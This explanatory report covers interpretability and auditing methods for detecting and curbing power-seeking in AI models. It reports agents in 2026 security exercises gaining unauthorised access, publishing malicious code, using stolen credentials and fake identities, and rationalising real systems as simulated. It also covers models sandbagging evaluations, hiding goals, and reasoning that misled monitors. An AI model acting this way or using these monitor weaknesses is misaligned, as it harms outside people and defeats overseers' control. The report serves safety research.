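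The eighth model shows how a detector can fail on a goal that is only sometimes active. The model steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if its instructions said that the customer was an enterprise. With those instructions, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials at a false positive rate of 2 percent. When the instructions described the customer as a free user, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the customer is a free user. If so, asking a model about power before release might reveal nothing about a dormant disposition.

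### Auditing games

An auditor often has to judge a whole model without knowing what might be wrong with it. Researchers test this ability with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is.

In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, Anthropic trained a model to score well with a biased grading system, and three of four teams found this hidden aim. The result was encouraging, but the game had no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it could not show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

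AISI's game later that year did include such models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging models, which hide their abilities during evaluations. A power-seeking model might do this to avoid restrictions. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study five models, two of which were sandbagging and three of which were harmless.

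The auditors classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar was fit for deployment, though it was sandbagging on most of the tasks. One of the harmless models was a small, trusted model disguised as a larger one, and the auditors found its mistakes suspicious because they expected it to be more capable.

The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar on many tasks, more clearly than any method based on transcripts or prompts. The auditors did not rely on this result because they had no good way to know whether to trust it. Probe scores also rose when a model used double negatives or repeated the options in a multiple-choice question, both harmless habits. A third model looked suspicious because the auditors had used too few ordinary conversations as a baseline. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, the other sandbagger, though the auditors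 noticed this when they told Oak to underperform and checked whether the scores rose.

The auditors did better when Taylor and colleagues let them train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct solution and looked for a sudden improvement across the whole test. This exposed Cedar and cleared one of the harmless models, bringing the score to two out of five. Later analysis showed that the method would probably have exposed Oak too, but the auditors did not have time to try it. However, harmless models sometimes improved too, and the method has no obvious equivalent for power-seeking, because one demonstration can bring out a hidden ability but not a hidden motive.

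The rules did not allow anyone to train the models against the probes, although detectors can weaken when someone optimises a model against them.

### What auditing tools add

A single game can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The agent could always chat with a model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any was right.

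| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools have another AI write many varied prompts and collect the model's outputs, without examining its internals. Of the tools in the table, only honesty steering uses activations, and it made the agent worse.

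Other internal tools helped in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations instead. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

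The agent discovered a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it. But with two of the automated prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each. In another case, where a model cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder produced relevant features about the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

Tools can also produce false leads. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to misalignment they did not have. When the agent had summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural testing tool, it often tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. None of the 14 planted behaviours was self-preservation or general power-seeking. An auditor who expects to find power-seeking could waste time in the same way.

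The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the evidence. Internal methods may also work better than these results suggest, because most of the results come from the target model Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues found to have unreliable insight into its own behaviour.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave unusually clear traces, but Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can produce a model that never reasons about its flaw, which leaves less to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the J-lens revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that kept more of their original chat quality. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted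 behaviours carries over to natural ones.

### When almost every transcript is harmless

Most of these tests contain many bad cases, but real use should contain very few. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where

- $p$ is the share of transcripts that are bad;
- $d$ is the detection rate, the share of bad transcripts that raise an alarm;
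- $f$ is the false positive rate.

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains power-seeking, and a detector catches 95 percent of these cases with a false positive rate of 1 percent. In a million transcripts, the detector flags 95 of the 100 that contain power-seeking and 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged transcripts, or about 0.9 percent, contain power-seeking.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because 99 percent of alarms would still be false even if the detector caught all 100 bad transcripts. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. None of the tests above shows that a detector can achieve a rate that low.

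The problem is worse if the detector checks every step of an agent's work. If the false positive rate is 1 percent per step and errors are independent, an honest agent has a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm in 100 steps. Errors within one run will probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but it could still be high.

Too many of the detector's alarms are false to justify automatic punishment or shutdown after each one, but it can still be a useful first filter. People who read 10,094 transcripts chosen at random should expect to find one bad case, while the 10,094 that the detector flagged contain 95. A probe can do this sorting with little extra compute because it uses activations that the model has already produced. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes partly for this reason, but caution that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

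A developer could run the flagged transcripts through a monitor that uses more compute before anyone reads them. If this monitor recognised 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1 percent of the harmless ones, people would receive about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms. The second rate could be higher, because the monitor would see only the harmless transcripts that the probe wrongly flagged, and many of these may be about administrator rights or security. At 10 percent, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8 percent of the transcripts people received would be real cases.

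Filtering works best for power-seeking that is recognisable on a close reading of the transcript. If the transcript looks innocent and only the activations look suspicious, a second monitor that reads the text will probably dismiss the alarm. Developers would need to follow up those cases differently, such as by running the agent again with a changed prompt or examining its activations with another method.

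## What looking inside added in release audits and incident investigations

Developers most need to find flaws that nobody planted. They have tried interpretability methods on ordinary models in audits before release and in investigations after incidents. In audits, the methods have mostly helped check whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. In 2026, investigators also used them on agents that had broken into other people's systems.

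### Test recognition that a model does not mention

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card that reports what the model can do and how it behaves in safety tests. Many of these tests stage a situation that tempts the model to misbehave. If the model recognises that the situation is staged, it may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and a model can have it without writing anything about it.

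In the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used natural language autoencoders to estimate how much of this recognition goes unstated. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations, including one in which the model could use blackmail. In 10 of the 16, the autoencoders' descriptions showed test recognition more than 5 percent of the time, while the rate of stated recognition mostly stayed near zero. An auditor who searched only the written reasoning might have concluded that the model believed almost every test was real. Rates just above 5 percent deserve some caution, though, because the method also flagged test recognition in 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts.

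In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. Its results were harder to interpret because suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested had only limited effects.

Auditors can also make the test harder to recognise instead of changing the model's activations. AISI extended Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in Petri itself. Auditors don't need to know how a model represents a test to use this approach, but they will have to keep improving the simulations as models get better at spotting them.

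### Two beliefs with opposite effects

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two beliefs a model may have about being in a test. If the model recognises that someone is testing its conduct, it will probably behave better. If it concludes that the people and systems around it are simulated, it may do things that it would otherwise refuse to do.

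This makes the effect of suppressing test recognition hard to predict. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it thinks the situation is real, 2 percent when it thinks someone is judging it, and 40 percent when it thinks nothing around it is real. If it thinks someone is judging it in 95 percent of test runs and that nothing is real in the other 5 percent, the measured rate is 3.9 percent, and removing both beliefs raises it to 10 percent. If the split is even, the measured rate is 21 percent, and removing both beliefs lowers it to 10 percent. With a split of about 79 to 21, the rate stays the same.

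So another possible explanation for the limited effects in Mythos Preview is that two effects partly cancelled. A direction built by contrasting tests with real use could easily contain both beliefs. To test this, auditors would have to build a separate direction for each belief and suppress them one at a time.

### What release decisions relied on

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows how little internal evidence counted in its overall judgement of Mythos Preview. It put the risk of harmful autonomous action at very low, but higher than for earlier models. For the half of the assessment that concerned the model's tendencies, it lists

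- the alignment audit;
- pilot use inside the company;
- checks on training data and training environments;
- experience with earlier models;
- tests of whether the model could act covertly.

Interpretability gets a brief mention as a further source of reassurance about recent models, and Anthropic calls the amount of it "limited".

To guard against power-seeking, the company checked whether its training environments encouraged the model to pursue goals reaching far into the real world, and whether gaining power, resources or influence would help the model earn a high reward. No environment scored highly on these criteria, and people who reviewed those with the highest scores found nothing concerning.

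This screening would miss power-seeking that training encourages only indirectly. Anthropic acknowledges that rewarding a model for long-range planning could in theory produce power-seeking later, even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. It believes that blackmail by Claude models came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In both cases, the reward data would show no sign of the problem. Anthropic expected such problems to be less severe because it saw no reason for them to be strategic or consistent across situations. With a reliable internal measure of a model's disposition to seek power, Anthropic could check that expectation directly.

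The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour alignment review. It argues that control should depend mainly on staged release and live monitoring.

Other companies' published work relies less on activations. The three approaches OpenAI describes for measuring alignment are all behavioural. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated shutdown resistance by changing the prompts and reading the model's written reasoning. These examples may not represent everything the two companies do internally. Reading activations could soon matter more as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 get better at reasoning without writing it out.

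### The break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each happened during a security exercise that an outside partner had built. The model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's machine. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

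Anthropic found these cases by searching transcripts. Its widest search covered about 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found no other incidents as severe. Writing hundreds of words about each activation would have been impractical at this scale, so Anthropic used interpretability methods only after it knew about the incidents.

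The run by Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model tried to open email accounts, looked for a phone number and money to pay for one, and tried to use credentials for payment services. It eventually published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout the run, the model generally called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

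In July, Anthropic largely accepted that account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

### Changing the evidence and asking again

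Most of the evidence for this revised account came from experiments on text. In one, Anthropic showed each piece of tool output from the run to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79 percent of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said this of only about 1 percent. It had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

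The comparison is slightly unfair to the original run, because the researchers directly asked the separate instances a question that nobody asked during the run. Even so, when the model took a position during the run, it chose the simulation more than 98 percent of the time.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the malicious software, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 percent of answers. By action 250, the figure was about 15 percent. It fell to almost zero after the model's software first condensed the earlier work into a summary. After a later summary, it rose to around 40 percent, though nothing external had given the model an obvious reason to change its answer.

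The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When a question came as a private note, the model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect.

Further experiments replayed the run from a chosen point after editing the evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to its plan, it wrote that the internet might be real about 88 percent of the time when the signs of a real system were made clearer, up from about 11 percent. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without the clearer signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real always stopped the model from publishing by its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

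Telling the model to stay within its task also worked better when the instruction was recent. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the instruction was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model continues largely because it has already started.

### What the activations added

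These experiments show that the model reasoned badly, but not whether it internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was fake. If it did, the written reasoning was a poor record of what drove its actions. If it did not, its reasoning had misled it, and developers would need to improve how it weighs evidence.

Anthropic looked for an answer with the template lens and natural language autoencoders. In sentences where the model described the environment as simulated without hedging, the template lens showed raised readings for words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. The model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. The researchers counted only cases where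 the surrounding text did not raise the question, so the autoencoder could not have copied the doubt from nearby words.

The word "real" is ambiguous in these descriptions. In one example, the model used a test card at what it called a simulated checkout, while the description referred to a real checkout page that had loaded. "Real" could mean that the page belonged to an actual payment company, or only that it worked. The verbaliser is also a language model and has learned that the company exists, so it may have added the word. Anthropic could test this by running the same exercise in a convincing simulation and counting how often the descriptions still contain "real".

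The autoencoder also produced descriptions that suggested rationalisation, such as one about building a justification for continuing. The researchers looked for them in 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its environment was simulated and its actions were harmless. They found a stable signal, defined as one covering at least 10 tokens in three of five repeated readings, in 103 answers (about 4 percent). They point out that this could be harmless, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the descriptions may simply summarise that text.

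They applied the same tools to a second incident, involving an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but then continued with the task in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped had no reliable signal.

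That comparison is a kind of control the other autoencoder results lack, but it may not be very informative. If the researchers used only the 15 answers left over from the 225, they had about a 48 percent chance of finding no signal in them even if the underlying rate was the same, 10 in 210.

Anthropic considers the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself, but says it weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. For the internal research model, the tools detected one point in the original run where the model seemed to be constructing reasons to continue. They otherwise detected no sign in its reasoning that it was holding back doubts.

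### Why investigators trusted words more

The investigators put most trust in written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions because, Anthropic says, researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Anthropic was less certain about edited replays and interpretability, because small choices in how researchers carry them out can change the results.

| Method | What it showed about Mythos 5 | Main weakness |
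|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model kept calling the internet a simulation | It may leave out or misstate what mattered |
| Follow-up questions | The model acknowledged possible harm less often as the run went on | Answers change with the wording |
| Edited replays | Evidence of reality changed what the model wrote more than what it did | Edited transcripts differ from the original situation |
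| Template lens and autoencoders | The model may have had unspoken doubts | Single-word readings are hard to interpret, and descriptions can be invented |

The ranking makes sense as a description of what people know how to read, but it is less convincing as a ranking of accuracy, because the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. It also misled one of the company's monitors, itself a Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the written reasoning, but about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions.

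Removing the reasoning from what the monitor reads would not work in every case. The monitor would probably have caught the internal research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A monitor that read activations might avoid both problems, since it would not need the model to mention the harm and would not read the model's arguments. However, the signal that the environment was real appeared in only 19 percent of the relevant actions by Mythos 5, and nobody has established how often it appears in harmless runs.

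Simpler detectors would have done well. Anthropic applied the classifiers that screen its public models for cyberattacks to the first three incidents. Each classifier flagged more than 40 percent of turns in every transcript, using what Anthropic calls probe classifier scores on the actions alone. Many of the flagged turns came before the model reached the internet, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

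But these classifiers detect hacking regardless of who asked for it. The exercise's legitimate instructions also triggered them. Anthropic leaves them off during security evaluations for this reason. They are adequate safeguards for ordinary users, who seldom need an AI to attack anything, but they can't distinguish an agent that stays within its task from one that goes beyond it.

### AISI's investigation

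Mythos 5 did something similar in July 2026 while AISI was testing it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

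AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the companies' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data leaving the network. Nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning or activations for this behaviour during the runs.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Both organisations have also arranged for METR to independently review their incidents.

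Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's analysis, edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model, when asked, said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside its task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

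They also collected 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas mere carelessness should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

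The team built 100 simulated exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
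| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Evaluation awareness may explain part of the large apparent improvement in newer Claude models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The result for GPT-6 Astra may instead make the model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it might behave better when it believes the results are real.

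The technique from the Sonnet 4.5 audit would help most here. Researchers could suppress the newer models' recognition of an alignment test, without changing their beliefs about simulation, and see whether the attacks return. Järviniemi and colleagues instead rely heavily on the models' own written reasoning and answers to questions, and they list this as a limitation.

The newer models did worse in Anthropic's own simulations than in AISI's test. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 31 percent of runs by Opus 5 and 33 percent by Mythos 5.1, compared with 82 percent by Mythos 5. It counted a wider range of acts than AISI's delivery figure does, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully, they always wrote, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. The measured rate for the same model can therefore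 differ by a factor of 30 or more between two reasonable tests.

### Was it power-seeking?

Mythos 5's actions fit the definition of power-seeking because it tried to acquire accounts, money and other people's credentials, and nothing in its task authorised it to take them from outsiders. In AISI's exercise, one agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind, so resources gained in one run were useful in another.

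The reasoning was also instrumental, since the model needed a phone number to open an email account, and the account to publish the software. But both organisations concluded that the agents were trying to complete their tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and no attempts to evade oversight. In AISI's case, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the proposed code.

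Two of Anthropic's other incidents support this conclusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Researchers also replayed the internal research model's run with instructions that let it quit without penalty. When its target had just gone offline, it quit within four turns every time. An agent that valued access for its own sake should have been slower to give it up.

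But after the internal model had spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it quit within 10 turns in only 40 percent of replays. Anthropic does not report the same experiment for Mythos 5, the model for which it would matter most. The researchers could also let Mythos 5 find the hidden information by legitimate means and see whether it keeps or discards the credentials it has collected.

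The remaining incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, shows why any test has to cover authorisation. The model knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays from one point in the run, it acted against the real system about 69 percent of the time. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice saying that access was forbidden reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and the remaining actions were mostly limited to reading. A stronger note from the user reduced the rate to zero. A detector that fires when the model recognises its target as real would have fired throughout this run, but that would not have shown that the model knew it was overstepping.

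The detector for knowing overreach proposed earlier would do better with Opus 4.7 if it learned to respond to the ban. It might fail with Mythos 5, because the model could sincerely deny doing anything unauthorised if biased reasoning had convinced it that everything was part of the exercise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

We also don't need to assume a desire for power to explain how such behaviour arises. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in their attempts to break out of restricted environments. It built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of eight ordinary Claude models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38 percent of runs. Such training could teach a model to complete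 tasks by any available means, which often include gaining access.

### Why the audits gave no warning

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The simulated exercises that Anthropic built after the incidents showed a difference that the earlier tests had missed. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39 percent.

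Anthropic says it had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its limits. Better interpretability tools alone would probably not have solved that problem, because an autoencoder can show what a model represents during a test but not what it would represent in a situation that nobody has staged.

Training records contained a weak warning sign. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes (0.025 percent), the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. For example, it used a colleague's payment card without clear permission on the grounds that it was in a test environment, which was true. The cases were concentrated in one group of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic found the pattern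 by classifying transcripts once it knew what to look for.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early versions of environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the variation seen between earlier runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it with a wider set of these environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

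Those models would make a good test for internal methods. Researchers could look for a measure that separates them using only activations from ordinary tasks, without a staged break-in. Anthropic would have needed such a measure when it chose between the two versions, because their behavioural scores were too close to decide the choice.

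## Can internal interventions hold the behaviour back?

A developer who has found a direction in a model's activations that represents power-seeking can subtract it while the model runs, or use it to influence what the model learns in training. The developer can also leave the activations unchanged and use a probe to trigger a block or a human review. Google already uses probes to trigger safeguards in Gemini, but these detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not the model's own aims. Changing the activations has a weaker record, partly because a direction that detects a trait well may do little to control it.

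### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where

- $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the new one;
- $v$ is the direction;
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is the strength, which is negative when the developer wants to weaken the trait.

In the earlier example, the activation $h$ = (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) scored 0.52 on the direction $v$ = (0.8, 0, 0.4), just above the threshold of 0.48. Steering with a strength of −0.5 adds −0.5$v$ to the activation, which becomes (0.1, 0.7, 0.1) and scores 0.12. But steering makes the same change to activations on harmless text. The average neutral activation, (0.1, 0.2, 0), drops from 0.08 to −0.32, a score that ordinary text might never produce without steering.

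Removal takes out only as much of the direction as the activation contains:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{|v|^2}\, v$$

Here $h \cdot v$ is the score, 0.52, and $|v|^2$ is the squared length of the direction, 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. The fraction is 0.65, so the formula subtracts 0.65 × (0.8, 0, 0.4) = (0.52, 0, 0.26) and leaves (−0.02, 0.7, 0.04). The new score is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.

Once $v$ is removed, every activation scores zero on it, even in an agent that goes on to seek power. A developer therefore can't use $v$ to check whether the removal worked.

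### Why a score of zero may not stop the behaviour

The agent's decision may depend on something that $v$ leaves out. In this example, $v$ gives the second number no weight, so removing $v$ leaves that number at 0.7. If the decision to add a login key depends on the second number, the agent still adds the key.

The model can also restore information that the developer removed. Each layer uses activations from earlier positions, so if the developer removes a direction at only one layer or position, a later layer can copy the information back from elsewhere. Removing the direction at every layer and position makes this harder, but is more likely to damage other abilities.

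A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral, either. Neutral prompts average 0.08 here, which is close to zero. But if they averaged 2 and power-seeking prompts averaged 3, an activation that scored zero would resemble neither group.

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that reliably controls a behaviour should produce or strengthen the behaviour when researchers add it, and suppress the behaviour when they remove it. A direction can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, adding an "ambition" direction might make an agent take extra access, even if agents that do this unprompted rely on a different internal mechanism. Removing the direction might then not stop those agents.

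### Tests on shutdown and survival

Davaripour's experiment on shutdown answers in Qwen3.5-0.8B is the closest to a direct test of steering against power-seeking. When his classifier detects a shutdown scenario and the model would answer KEEP, the procedure tries up to five steering strengths, from 1 to 20 percent of the activation's length. It uses the smallest one that changes the answer to STOP without shifting much probability from KEEP and STOP to other outputs. If none does, it leaves the model unsteered.

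The procedure succeeded at two of 84 opportunities in new scenarios, raising the share of STOP answers from 39.6 to 40.6 percent. Both successes were in scenarios about shutting down Qwen itself, and the procedure failed at all 51 opportunities that involved some other process. It changed none of the model's decisions on 96 unrelated tasks, although the classifier mistook eight of them for shutdown scenarios.

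The check that keeps the procedure harmless would be hard to use with an agent. The benchmark labels which answer means KEEP, so the procedure can reject any change in the wrong direction. An agent at a command line has thousands of possible commands, none of them labelled this way. A developer who could recognise the command that keeps the agent running could simply block it.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports a clearer effect. The researchers made a persona vector for self-preservation and added it at every step as models under survival pressure wrote their answers. Negative strengths lowered the rate of risky choices and positive strengths raised it. A change in both directions is better evidence than a drop alone, because a model confused by steering might also make fewer risky choices. The researchers warn that large strengths may affect the model's overall performance.

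Neither experiment covers acquiring access or resources. The closest test is still Zou and colleagues' work on text adventures, which targeted power-seeking and immorality together. No published experiment seems to have steered an agent with real tools and counted how often it acquired access it didn't need.

Such an experiment would have to be large because the behaviour is rare. If steering halved the rate from 2 percent of tasks to 1 percent, researchers would need roughly 2,300 tasks with steering and 2,300 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

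Results on related traits are somewhat encouraging. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B malicious instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering restored the better behaviour. The most useful methods took account of how far each activation already pointed along the steering direction. They worked about as well as a uniform push, but preserved more of the models' abilities and avoided a build-up of repetition over long conversations. However, an agent that seeks power because of its training may respond differently from a model that was instructed to misbehave.

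### Detecting a trait and controlling it

Developers might expect to get both a detector and a control from the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where

- $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept;
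- $\Sigma$ records how activations vary within each group;
- $\lambda$ sets how far the formula ignores that variation, and $I$ is the identity matrix;
- $\propto$ means that only the direction matters, not its length.

The formula adjusts the direction to separate the two groups well when $\lambda$ is small, and gives the difference of means when $\lambda$ is very large. For each model, the researchers compared directions at strengths that disturbed its predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction could do better only because it was applied more strongly.

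For both truthfulness and sentiment, in each of the three models tested, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. The best detectors had AUROCs of 96 to 98 percent, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference of means. Yet for truthfulness, steering with the best detector moved the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means.

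The earlier example of prompt length suggests why this happens. Subtracting that probe's direction also raises the second number, which the probe uses only to correct for length.

Detectors also carried over to other models more reliably than steering directions. When Sadeghi and Becker translated truthfulness and sentiment directions from one model to another, detectors kept 81 to 91 percent of their advantage over chance, while steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. A company that moves a power-seeking direction to its next model might therefore still be able to detect the behaviour but lose much of its ability to control it.

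Some directions even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between positions. In a Qwen model, one head's direction identified wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 97 percent. Adding the direction made the model favour such answers less, and subtracting it, which a developer might do as a safeguard, made the model favour them more.

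They found similar directions for corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct or change it) and three other concepts. They searched for the strongest examples, so the results don't show how common these directions are. Their partial remedy checks whether steering one head makes later heads register the concept as present or absent. Reversing the steering for heads where it had the wrong effect improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. The check classified about 81 percent of their examples correctly, so developers would still have to test how the intervention affects behaviour.

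### What successful steering proves about a direction

Even steering that works does not show that the model itself uses the direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors must produce the same behaviour. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

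where $J$ is a Jacobian like the one in the J-lens, here for the output scores. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect on the scores, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$.

In the J-lens example, the score for "access" was the first number plus twice the third. Adding $v$ = (0.8, 0, 0.4) raises that score by 1.6, and so does adding (0, 3, 0.8), although the two vectors have little in common. A real model has many thousands of output scores, but Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that its activations still contain directions that barely affect any of them.

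One study tested two models on five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the results by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects, although their directions differed greatly.

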